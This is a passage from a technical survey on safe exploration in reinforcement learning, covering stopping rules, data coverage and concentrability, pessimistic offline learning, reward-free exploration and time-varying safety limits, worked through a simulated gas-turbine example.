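Prajapat and colleagues' worst-case bound on the number of readings also improves on SafeMDP's because it contains no factor for the number of states. Any reading where the interval is at least ε wide counts as progress, so the car can choose a convenient one near its goal instead of visiting the most uncertain place each time. After each reading, it plans its next move from where it is, as long as it still has a safe way back.

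The guarantee holds only if the machine can approach danger and turn back. A pendulum that can swing in only one direction cannot do this, because once it is close enough to detect an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision.

Prajapat and colleagues tested the car in three simulated layouts, and it never broke the safety limit. In one layout, the marked goal was unsafe, and the car found the best reachable point without exploring the whole area. In another, a large obstacle stood between the car and its goal, and the car took 146 readings and had to explore almost everything to get round it. Goal-directed exploration reduced exploration only slightly there because the only safe route was far from the direct one.

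### Stopping when the model is good enough

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the safety limits are known but the program has to learn how the machine responds to its controls. It must learn this in one continuous run, because nobody can put a drone back at its starting point after every manoeuvre.

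SageDynX keeps a set of all the models that fit the data. It allows a plan only if the plan satisfies the limits and ends in a safe region under every model in the set. To learn something new, it picks a safe plan that would reach an unfamiliar state under at least one model. If that model is wrong, the machine may end up somewhere else. The difference then shows where the model was wrong, so the attempt provides useful data either way.

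SageDynX uses two estimates of reward to decide when to stop:

- The optimistic value is the most that any plan could earn under the most favourable model in the set.
- The pessimistic value is what the best plan that is safe under all the models would earn under the average model, minus a deduction for the uncertainty along its course.

Exploration ends when the pessimistic value is within K · ε of the optimistic value, where ε is the engineers' tolerance and K is a constant that depends on the problem. If K · ε is 0.5 and the values are 12.0 and 11.2, the system continues exploring. If further data change them to 11.8 and 11.4, it stops. The final policy is then within K · ε of the best safe policy, as long as the system could have reached that best policy through gradual, safe changes.

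The deduction can be large for long plans, because a small error at one step may grow at every later step. If errors can grow by 20% per step, the formula multiplies the uncertainty at the twentieth step by 1.2¹⁹, or about 32. The program therefore needs an accurate model along the best route, but the model can be less accurate elsewhere. In the worst case, the program still has to learn the machine's behaviour everywhere the machine can safely go.

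Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on car racing and on a drone flying through obstacles under aerodynamic effects. They report that it quickly converged to near-optimal behaviour without compromising safety. The guarantee assumes that the program starts with an accurate model of the machine's behaviour inside the initial safe region. Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind hitting the drone, also set a lower limit on ε, so an engineer cannot require a policy arbitrarily close to the best one.

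Engineers with a performance target could use these two values much as BEE-GPI uses its lower and upper bounds. They could stop once the pessimistic value reached the target, or give up once the optimistic value fell below it.

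## What data does each rule leave for learning?

The quality of the policy that the learning algorithm can find after exploration ends depends on how much of the range of states and actions the recorded data cover, how well the machine performed during the recording, and whether the data include what the best policy would do.

### Two data sets from the turbine model

Hans and colleagues learned policies from both exploration runs on BurnSim. In the second run, the backup policy, learned from a teacher, kept the system to a smaller area. They report that this area still included every part of the state space that the best policy passes through.

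The policies were learned with two methods, dynamic programming and neural fitted Q-iteration. Dynamic programming calculates a value for each recorded state and action by combining the reward with the value of the next state. For a state without a record, it uses the nearest recorded state. Neural fitted Q-iteration trains a neural network to predict the same values. It fits the network to all the transitions many times, each time using the previous network to estimate the value of the next state. The table shows the policies' average rewards. The best possible average is 1.166.

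| Learning method | First run, larger area | Second run, smaller area |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Neural fitted Q-iteration found the best policy from both data sets, while dynamic programming fell 0.2% short with the first and 2.9% short with the second. Hans and colleagues attributed this to the network's better generalization. The right action in the nearest recorded state can be wrong in the actual state, for example if it adds fuel when the humming is already too strong. A network fits a smooth surface to all the data, so records on both sides of a gap help estimate the values inside it.

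With a performance target of 1.16, the second data set would have been good enough for one learning method but not the other. Engineers should check the target with the method they intend to use in the end, because a weaker method could keep the machine exploring for data that the better one does not need.

A network does not always fill gaps in the data well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a case in which fitted methods of this kind never converge, even with unlimited data and a function class that contains the right one. Each round fits a new function to values calculated from the last, so the class must also be able to represent all these intermediate values. A larger network does not necessarily help, because it adds functions whose updated values may fall outside the class.

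Both turbine runs continued until nothing was left to explore, so the table compares two areas rather than two stopping rules. The second run also lasted almost twice as long and used a different route-planning method, so even the effect of the smaller area is hard to isolate.

### Measuring coverage and quality

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a measure for each of the first two properties:

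coverage = different state–action pairs in the data / different pairs in a reference data set

quality = (average return − return of a poor policy) / (return of an expert − return of a poor policy)

The reference data set has as many transitions as the recorded data and comes from the full training history of an ordinary learning algorithm. If the reference set contains 40,000 different pairs and the recorded data contain 30,000, the coverage is 0.75. If an expert earns 90 per run, a random policy earns 10 and the recorded runs average 50, the quality is 0.5.

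Engineers often have no expert to compare with. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2021) proposes two indicators that need only the data and some basic knowledge of the task. The first is the gap between the best recorded run and the average, divided by the average. If a turbine averages 0.725 and its best run earns 1.0, this indicator is 0.38. The second is how random the recorded actions are, which is a rough sign of exploration.

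They ranked 28 benchmark data sets by a combination of the two indicators, giving the first twice as much weight, and compared the ranking with how much offline learning improved on each data set's average. The rank correlation was 0.75 for 16 data sets from an industrial control task and 0.85 for 12 from simulated robots. For the industrial data, however, the correlation was 0.91 for the first indicator alone and only 0.13 for the randomness of the actions. Some of these data came from a controller so bad that random actions raised the average and left less room for improvement. Without those data, the correlation for randomness was 0.83.

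Exploration can also cover the wrong areas. Three of the robot data sets came from purely random actions. Learning from them improved on the average return by a factor of almost 16 for one robot and about 4.5 for another, but hardly at all for the third.

Swazinna and colleagues also tried to measure coverage by volume. They drew a box between the smallest and largest recorded values of each state variable and calculated its share of the whole state space. This share did not correlate with exploration or performance. Two records in opposite corners of the state space would be enough to make the box as large as possible, so a wide range of recorded fuel and humming levels is weak evidence that an explorer has covered a turbine well.

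### How well do the data cover one policy?

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage for a particular policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the policy spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data that consists of this pair. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

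C = max over s, a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If C is 1, the data contain the same mix of state-action pairs as the policy's own behaviour. If C is large, the policy relies on a pair that is rare in the data. If the data lack a pair that the policy uses, C is infinite.

Suppose a machine has two states, low power and high power, and starts at low power. From either state, adding fuel leads to high power and cutting fuel leads to low power. Let the good policy be to always add fuel. With a discount factor of 0.8, it spends 20% of its time at low power and 80% at high power. The table gives the good policy's coefficient for three data sets, along with the largest coefficient of any policy.

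| | Good policy's time | Even data | Mostly the good policy | Mostly low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low power, add fuel | 20% | 25% | 18% | 49% |
| Low power, cut fuel | 0% | 25% | 5% | 49% |
| High power, add fuel | 80% | 25% | 72% | 1% |
| High power, cut fuel | 0% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| C for the good policy | | 3.2 | 1.1 | 80 |
| Largest C of any policy | | 4 | 20 | 80 |

The even data cover every policy fairly well. Data mostly from the good policy cover that policy almost perfectly, but they have a coefficient of 20 for a policy that always cuts fuel, because only 5% of the records show fuel being cut at low power. In the last data set, the good policy's most important step is almost absent. An explorer that stops soon after leaving its starting region might produce data like this.

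### Why pessimistic learning needs less coverage

An ordinary learning algorithm chooses the policy with the highest estimated value. As Jiang and Xie explain, the data must then cover both the best policy and the one the algorithm chooses. Nobody knows beforehand which policy that will be, so the usual guarantee requires data that cover every policy the algorithm could choose.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a machine with a single state to show the problem. Suppose the best setting always earns 0.5, and ten others each earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The data contain 990 trials of the best setting and one trial of each of the others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten earned 1 in its only trial. If so, the ordinary algorithm chooses a setting that earned 1, although its true average is 0.25.

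A pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from each average:

penalty = √( log(2K/δ) / (2N) )

K is the number of settings and N is the number of trials of a given setting. With K = 11 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.06 for the best setting and 1.74 for the others. The lower estimate is 0.44 for the best setting and −0.74 for a setting with lucky results, so the algorithm correctly chooses the best setting. Hans used a similar lower estimate to choose between finished policies, whereas here the algorithm uses it during learning.

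For machines with many states, Jiang and Xie give bounds of the same form for both kinds of learning. Apart from a constant factor, the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most

V_max / (1 − γ) · √( C · log(F · P/δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, and *n* the number of transitions. F and P are the numbers of value functions and policies from which the algorithm can choose. In ordinary learning, C is the largest coefficient of any of these policies. In pessimistic learning, it is the coefficient of the comparison policy alone. For the two-state machine with data mostly from the good policy, the values of C are 20 and 1.1, so ordinary learning needs 18 times as many transitions for the same guarantee.

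Any policy can serve as the comparison, so even if the data don't cover the best policy, a pessimistic algorithm can still learn one that is nearly as good as the best policy the data cover well. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proves that coverage of the comparison policy is also enough for a method that first learns a model of the machine.

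Covering every policy can be impossible even without a safety limit. Jiang and Xie give the example of a machine whose possible paths branch like a tree and never meet again. With three actions at each of eight steps, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 paths, so at least one path gets no more than 1/6,561 of the records for the final step. A policy that always follows that path has a coefficient of at least 6,561, and some path will have this problem however the engineers collect the data.

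For a safe explorer, the coefficient is infinite for any policy that crosses the safety limit, because the explorer collects no data beyond it. The guarantee for ordinary learning can therefore apply only if the engineers restrict the algorithm to policies that stay inside the explored area. A pessimistic algorithm already favors such policies because it gives unexplored states low reward estimates. This makes it well suited to safe exploration, but its reward estimates don't prove whether a state is safe.

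### Experiments with different data sets

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests how the coverage and quality of data affect learning. It uses six simulated tasks and five sources of data: random actions, an expert, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data, an expert that acts at random 20% of the time, and the full training history of a learning algorithm. Collecting data five times for each combination of task and source gave 150 data sets. Running nine learning algorithms five times each on every data set produced 6,750 policies.

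Algorithms that imitate the recorded behaviour did well only with high-quality data. Ordinary Q-learning methods needed high coverage. Methods that keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour worked with high quality, high coverage, or moderate levels of both. Most algorithms learned well from the training histories, which had a good balance of coverage and quality.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found a similar difference between two algorithms, consistent with the theory. DQN, an ordinary Q-learning method, needed some coverage even when the data were rich in rewards, while CQL, a pessimistic method, hardly gained from more coverage.

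The results of a scheduling experiment fit this pattern less well. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a pessimistic algorithm to assign factory jobs to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. The training data came from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which improves schedules by recombining them), both together, or random choices. The last column shows how much longer the learned policy's schedules took than the best known ones.

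| Source of the data | Coverage | Quality | Excess time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 1.0 | 0.58 | 12.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 3.0 | 0.89 | 13.1% |
| Both | 4.0 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Random choices | 7.7 | 0.58 | 10.7% |

The random data led to the best policy, even though the best random schedules were 28% too long. Across these and some further data sets, better coverage was associated with better results (coverage had a rank correlation of −0.95 with excess time), while data quality had no clear relation to the results. Van Remmerden and colleagues suggest that poor schedules help a pessimistic algorithm tell bad actions from merely unfamiliar ones.

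The advantage is modest, and the data sets differed in size. The dispatching rules produced 16 schedules per problem, random choices 100 and the genetic algorithm 200. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since the genetic algorithm produced the most schedules but gave the worst result. In a further test on smaller problems, however, random data were barely ahead, at 11.6% compared with 11.9%.

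Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute the success of random data to two features of scheduling. The reward at each step measures exactly how much that step adds to the total time, and every schedule has the same number of steps, so random choices always produce a complete schedule. When they added a 10% chance of breaking off at each step, only about one in 200 schedules for the smaller problems would have been completed. The excess time rose to 39.1% with random data and 27.4% with data from dispatching rules. Random data also lost their advantage when the reward was less precise or came only at the end.

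Other work mostly favours coverage too. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large groups of interacting decision-makers, found that performance correlated strongly with data coverage and less strongly with data quality, except when the data was purely expert or purely random. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that results generally improved as the data covered more states, even as the recorded actions got worse. It recommends high coverage, particularly around the states the best policy is likely to visit.

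*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated robot arm to compare random actions with eight exploration algorithms that look for novelty or variety and ignore the reward. The random data worked best for a reaching task. The exploration algorithms had moved the arm to many positions outside its workspace, where it could earn little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point.

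They also collected between 100,000 and 10 million transitions with each method on a simulated walking robot. More data generally led to better policies, although the gains on a running task had begun to level off by 10 million. This comparison is close to stopping the same explorer earlier or later, but it had no safety limit or performance target. The other experiments varied who or what collected the data, so they provide only indirect evidence about the two stopping rules.

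### The data when a performance target ends exploration

If the engineers confirm a performance target with real runs and keep the records, the data are guaranteed to cover at least one policy well. Suppose these runs make up a fifth of the data. Each pair's share of the data is then at least a fifth of its share of the policy's time, so the policy's coefficient is at most 5, whatever the rest of the data look like. Given enough transitions, a pessimistic algorithm trained on these data should come close to the policy's performance.

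The engineers already have that policy, so they would probably learn again only to find a better one. Whether they can find one from the data depends on how high the target was. On the turbine, a target of 1.0 can end exploration at level 1, with little or no data at fuel levels above 0.50. The 22-step cycle that earns 1.166 uses fuel levels above 0.50 in half of its steps and reaches 0.80. Each increase beyond 0.45 takes another exploratory action, so the explorer cannot reach 0.80 before level 7. If exploration stops at level 1, the coefficient of the best policy is therefore infinite, and the theory guarantees nothing better than the mediocre policy that met the target.

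An explorer that proceeds level by level thus misses whole regions when it stops early, rather than a few records from everywhere. The schedules that stopped at random had a similar gap, because most of them lacked the later steps. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the good results with random data would not carry over to an exploration that ends at a low level.

Another likely weakness is that the data contain few alternative actions, especially if most of the data come from repeated runs of one policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes how hard it is to outperform the recorded behaviour when each state appears with only one action. The turbine's second backup policy, learned from a teacher's short run, had this problem.

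Missing data near the safety limit could do more harm. The turbine's reward rises with fuel up to 0.50, and the records contain no sign of the humming that builds up above that level, so an algorithm that extends the trend would add more fuel. A pessimistic algorithm would probably stay at 0.50 and lose some reward. An ordinary one might learn a policy that moves toward the dangerous region, so the safety function would have to stay active when the policy runs. The averages in the data may also be slightly too high, because exploration ended on a good result.

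A little extra exploration may reduce these problems. Yarats and colleagues mixed task-specific data with exploratory data while keeping the total at a million transitions. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3, an algorithm not designed for offline learning, to match an offline method trained only on task-specific data. Engineers could therefore keep exploring for a while after meeting the target, within the same safety limits, by trying rarely used actions near the policy's path.

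### The data after full coverage

Full coverage, as Hans and colleagues describe it, leaves data on alternatives to the best policy's actions and on what happens close to the safety limit. If exploration went as planned, the data still contain no fatal transitions, so the algorithm has to use the safety function or pessimism to identify which actions lie beyond the limit.

Most of these data describe places that a good policy would never visit. On a deterministic machine like BurnSim, the best cycle needs only 22 different transitions, while the first run took about 52,000 steps. If one of the 22 appears only once, the coefficient of the best policy is at least

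(1/22) / (1/52,000) ≈ 2,400

This data looks very poor, yet neural fitted Q-iteration found the best policy. On a machine without randomness, a single record fully shows an action's result, whereas the theory allows for random outcomes. On a noisy real turbine, trying each action once could leave the algorithm with very inaccurate estimates, even after the explorer has covered the whole area.

Irrelevant records are mainly a waste of trials, because they do not weaken the guarantee for a good policy. The bound depends on n/C, which equals the smallest value of N(s, a)/d(s, a) over the pairs that the policy uses. Here N(s, a) is the number of records of the pair. Adding records of other pairs increases n and C in the same proportion, so n/C does not change.

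A grid of 400 squares with four moves each has 1,600 square-move pairs. If a good policy divides its time equally among 40 of them, ten records of every pair, or 16,000 in total, give the policy a coefficient of 40. Collecting 400 records with the policy itself would give a coefficient of 1 and the same n/C of 400. Full coverage therefore needs 40 times as many records in this example, but an explorer would have to know the right 40 pairs beforehand to collect only the 400.

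Irrelevant data can also make learning harder for some methods. Yarats and colleagues found that imitation and a method that stays close to the recorded actions performed poorly on data that mixed different behaviours, while TD3 learned well from it. After full coverage, engineers should therefore avoid methods that copy the explorer's most frequent behaviour, much of which comes from the backup policy.

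How full coverage is defined also affects what the algorithm can learn. SafeMDP can collect little data in the interior of the safe area, where the best policy may spend most of its time, while CoLSAFE-MDP collects safety data more evenly. With either method, engineers who want a good policy could record the reward with every reading and add some trials along the most promising routes before they stop.

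## Can the data be reused when the task or the system changes?

A performance target is tied to one reward. When exploration ends at μ0, the data suit the policy that met the target and possibly little else. If the operators later want less wear, the reward changes, and the old records may contain nothing about the states that now matter. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that engineers often adjust rewards by trial and error until the system behaves as intended. After full coverage, they could compute a policy for each new reward from the existing records instead of exploring again after every adjustment. This is probably the best argument for exploring widely.

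### Exploring before anyone has chosen a reward

In Jin and colleagues' reward-free exploration, the system first explores without any reward and records which states its actions lead to. The engineers then set a reward, and the program computes a policy from the records alone. With high probability, each policy is within ε of the best one for its reward. This holds for any number of rewards, even if the engineers choose them after seeing earlier results.

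To collect the data, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for each pair of state and step in the episode, given for being in that state at that step. This produces a set of policies that together reach every state worth reaching. The system then runs policies chosen at random from this set.

The algorithm ignores states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability. If even the policy most likely to reach a state does so only once in a million episodes, and an episode has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, that state can change the expected total reward by at most 0.00001. But if the turbine breaks in that state and the penalty for damage is a million, the state would change the expected total by 1, so the guarantee can't replace a safety limit.

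### A stopping rule that covers every reward

Jin and colleagues fix the number of episodes in advance. RF-UCRL, the reward-free algorithm of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses the data to decide when to stop. For each state *s*, action *a* and step *h* of an episode with H steps, it computes a limit on how wrong the model's forecast of future reward can be:

E_h(s, a) = min[ H − h, (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ over s′ of p(s′) · max over a′ of E_{h+1}(s′, a′) ]

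Here *n* is the number of times the system has tried the action in that state at that step, p(s′) is the estimated probability that the action leads to *s′*, and β is a caution factor. The square-root term accounts for errors in estimating the action's immediate outcome, and the sum adds errors from later steps. An untried action gets the largest possible error, H − h. With high probability, the limit holds for every policy and every reward at once.

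In each state, the system takes the action with the largest E, so it goes where its forecasts are worst. Exploration ends when the largest E in the starting state is at most ε/2. The threshold is half of ε because the forecasts for two policies can be wrong in opposite directions. With ε = 1, for example, the best policy might be worth 6.0 and another policy 5.0, but both could be forecast at 5.5. The system might then pick the worse one, but it would lose no more than 1.

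The errors shrink slowly. For a machine with 20 states and 3 actions, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 131 after 4,000 tries of an action. With five steps left, the square-root term is then about 1.3 out of a possible 5.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared RF-UCRL with BPI-UCRL, their algorithm for a single reward. They tested both on a chain of 31 positions, with a reward at the right-hand end and each episode starting in the middle. RF-UCRL explored the whole chain, while BPI-UCRL concentrated on the half with the reward and could stop after far fewer episodes. If the reward later moved to the left-hand end, BPI-UCRL's data would be of little use.

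### The price of reuse

*Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) improves the stopping rule with error terms that shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of tries. When n rises from 100 to 400, such a term falls to a quarter of its value instead of half, so the paper's algorithm, RF-Express, moves on sooner to actions it has tried less.

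The table compares the number of episodes for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The last column uses the same machine as above, with ε = 1.

| Method | Rewards | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | any | H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε | 4.8 trillion |
| RF-UCRL | any | H⁴SA · (log(1/δ) + S)/ε² | 14 million |
| RF-Express | any | H³SA · (log(1/δ) + S)/ε² | 1.4 million |
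| Best known methods for one reward | one | H³SA · log(1/δ)/ε² | 180,000 |

Only the ratios are informative. With its constants, the theorem for RF-Express allows more than 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes on this small machine.

Collecting data that can be reused for any reward takes more episodes by a factor of 1 + S/log(1/δ), the ratio between the last two rows. This factor is about 7.7 for 20 states and about 135 for 400. With one known reward, the program needs only the average future value of each action's outcomes. The extra S arises when the reward is not yet known, because a later reward could depend on any possible next state and the program has to learn the probability of each one. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can avoid the extra S in the worst case. At a fixed confidence level, any reward-free method needs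 at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes.

Engineers can avoid much of this extra exploration if they can list the possible rewards. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning a near-optimal policy for each of M known rewards takes only about log M times as many episodes as learning one for a single reward. Ten rewards take about 2.3 times as many episodes as one, whereas exploring separately for each would take ten times as many. The saving is possible because every transition provides information about the system, whichever reward it was pursuing at the time.

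Their algorithm draws one of the rewards at random before each learning episode and follows the most promising policy for it. After a batch of episodes, it compares an optimistic and a conservative estimate for each reward and multiplies that reward's chance of selection by

exp(gap / H)

before rescaling the chances to add up to 1. With H = 10, a reward with a gap of 5 gains about 49% on one with a gap of 1, so the system spends more time on the tasks that it understands least.

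The rewards don't have to be known during exploration. Ridel and Cohen obtain a similar leading term for rewards from a limited class, as long as nobody uses the data to choose the class. An engineer who keeps adjusting a reward in response to the last policy breaks that condition and needs the stronger guarantee, which includes a factor of S.

### Adding a safety limit

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, add a limit on the expected cost of each episode. Their method, SWEET, starts from a baseline policy that is known to stay below the limit:

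1. The system runs only the baseline policy until the model's forecasts for it are accurate enough.
2. The program then considers every policy whose estimated cost, plus the possible error, stays within the limit. It runs the one with the largest possible error.
3. Exploration ends when even that error is below a set value.

After that, the engineers can set any reward and a new cost limit, as long as some policy can stay below the new limit by a margin.

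The paper's title is a little optimistic, because the bound on the number of episodes contains a factor of 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the cost limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. If costs run from 0 to 1, the gap can't be larger than the limit, so a limit of 0.1 multiplies the bound by at least 100 and a limit of 0.01 by at least 10,000. Planning with a different cost limit can add a similar factor. These are upper bounds, so a real run may need fewer episodes.

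Data from safe policies can be reused under a later, looser limit when the limit applies to average cost. The proof relies on mixing policies across episodes. Suppose the limit on average safety cost per episode is 0.10, the baseline policy averages 0.05, and another policy averages 0.95. A system that ran the second policy in one episode out of 18 would still average 0.10, so the explorer can learn about that policy without exceeding the limit. Mixing is not acceptable on a gas turbine, where even one fatal transition is too many. Under a hard threshold τ, the data can be reused for later rewards only inside the safely explorable area, and relaxing the threshold means exploring again.

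SWEET also needs its baseline from the start. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that may break the limits during an initial estimation phase. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs after this phase is safe, including those it uses to explore before the engineers settle their preferences between objectives. On real equipment, the estimation phase would need some other protection.

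### From power to wear

If exploration in the turbine model heads straight for high power and stops at a target of 1.16, most of the records come from the 22-step cycle between fuel levels of 0.25 and 0.80 and from trips home under the ready-made controller. The resulting data set is narrow, with few records of the turbine operating in other ways.

The operators later find that every change of fuel strains the turbine, and they subtract 0.20 from the reward for each change. The cycle changes the fuel at every step, so its average reward falls from 1.166 to 0.966. Holding the fuel at 0.50 still gives 1.0 and is now the better policy.

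They also want a way to quiet the turbine quickly when it is humming strongly. From a fuel level of 0.55 and humming of 2.08, cutting the fuel at every step brings the humming below 0.05 in eight steps. Once settled, neither the cycle nor the controller brings it below 0.08.

| Fuel | Humming | Action needed for less wear | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | keep the fuel | adding and cutting fuel |
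| 0.25 | 0.31 | cut the fuel | adding fuel |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | cut the fuel | nothing, because the turbine never entered this state |

In the first two rows, the data include the state but not the action. A good learning method might guess the results from neighbouring records, but it would take only three exploratory actions to supply everything in the table.

Coverage doesn't help if nobody recorded the relevant quantity. For example, if wear depends on blade temperature but the records contain only fuel and humming, the engineers can't calculate the new reward even after a complete exploration. Recording every available sensor takes little effort compared with exploring.

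### When the machine itself changes

Old records stay accurate when only the reward changes, but they can become wrong when parts age or the turbine switches to a new fuel. Suppose ageing raises the factor 2 in BurnSim's humming formula to 2.2. At a fuel level of 0.50, the humming used to stay constant, but now it grows by 10% per step, and a turbine held at this level crosses the safety threshold on the 45th step.

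The safety records are out of date too. If the system adds fuel at 0.80, with humming of 0.58, the lowest reward afterwards is now −4.86, down from −0.23. A safety function fitted to the old records would classify the action as safe, although it now ends in a fatal transition.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) notes that earlier methods, including SafeMDP, assumed a safety measure that does not change over time. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, drop this assumption for the tuning of machine settings. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, needs a limit L(t) on how much the safety measure can change between one time step and the next. At each step, it widens every old confidence interval by this amount at both ends before combining it with new data. A setting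 *x′* counts as safe only if some setting *x* in the previous safe set satisfies

l(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ τ

where l(x) is the lower bound at *x* and L limits the change per unit of distance, as in SafeMDP.

A certificate of safety therefore expires. With τ = 0, L = 0.5 per metre and a possible change of 0.02 per day, a setting with a lower bound of 0.7 remains certified for 34 days without new readings. A neighbour one metre away, certified only through this setting, starts with a margin of 0.2 and remains certified for 9 days. The certified area shrinks from its edge inwards, and the states that were hardest to certify usually lose certification first.

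L(t) can vary, so the engineers could set it to 0.5 for the day a new fuel arrives. The setting in the example would then still count as safe, but its neighbour would not. To choose that value, the engineers have to know how large the effect of the new fuel can be, which is another constant that is hard to obtain.

The safe set can become empty, because nothing is safe any more or because the margin excludes settings that are still safe. TVSafeOpt then stops, and the operators need another way to keep the machine safe. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a realistic model of gas compressors, where it remained safe. Their proof that it finds near-optimal settings covers only periods in which the machine has stopped changing.

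### What to keep for a restart

Li and colleagues mention an earlier method that restarts exploration from a backup policy when it detects a change. They warn that the detector may not react reliably while the change is under way. If the engineers plan for a restart, whatever triggers it, they need more than the transitions:

- *Unexplored safe actions.* These include each state's level and a route to it, so that the system can continue from the edge of the known area.
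- *Refused actions, with the forecast that ruled them out.* A better backup policy or a less cautious estimate might permit them.
- *Safety estimates and the readings behind them.* Each reading needs a date and the operating conditions, such as the type of fuel, because the program has to widen old intervals according to their age.
- *The backup policy.* If the engineers replace it, the old safety records no longer show what would happen.
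- *The failure probability already used.* Two explorations with δ = 0.05 each can together fail with a probability of up to 10%.

After the machine changes, the backup policy needs a test before the system relies on it. On the aged turbine, the ready-made controller still reduces the humming, but by only about 13% over two steps, compared with 28% before. A sensible order, based on SWEET's opening stage, is to run the cautious policy alone until the forecasts for it are accurate again, and then widen the search.

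### Cover everything now or resume later?

Whether wide coverage is worthwhile depends on how many tasks will follow. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* puts the break-even point at roughly as many tasks as there are states. With the confidence term included, the formulas above give about eight tasks for 20 states and δ = 0.05. Both figures overstate the case for wide coverage because they assume that each new task starts without any data. A system that resumes exploration keeps its old transitions, and Chen and Zhang's result shows how much tasks can share.

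Ageing data strengthens the case for waiting. If each of 400 states needs a fresh reading every 34 days, the system must take about 12 readings a day to keep its coverage valid. A policy that uses 40 of those states needs only slightly more than one reading a day. Normal operation supplies these readings except on the route home, which the machine may use only in emergencies, so the operators have to schedule tests of that route.

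Resuming exploration has drawbacks that the formulas leave out. Operators may have to take the turbine out of production, and each restart brings new trials near the edge of the certified area. Some machines are available for experiments only before they enter service. If the task changes after that, operators can use only the existing data, and if exploration stopped at the first good policy, the data may not contain a better one for the new task.
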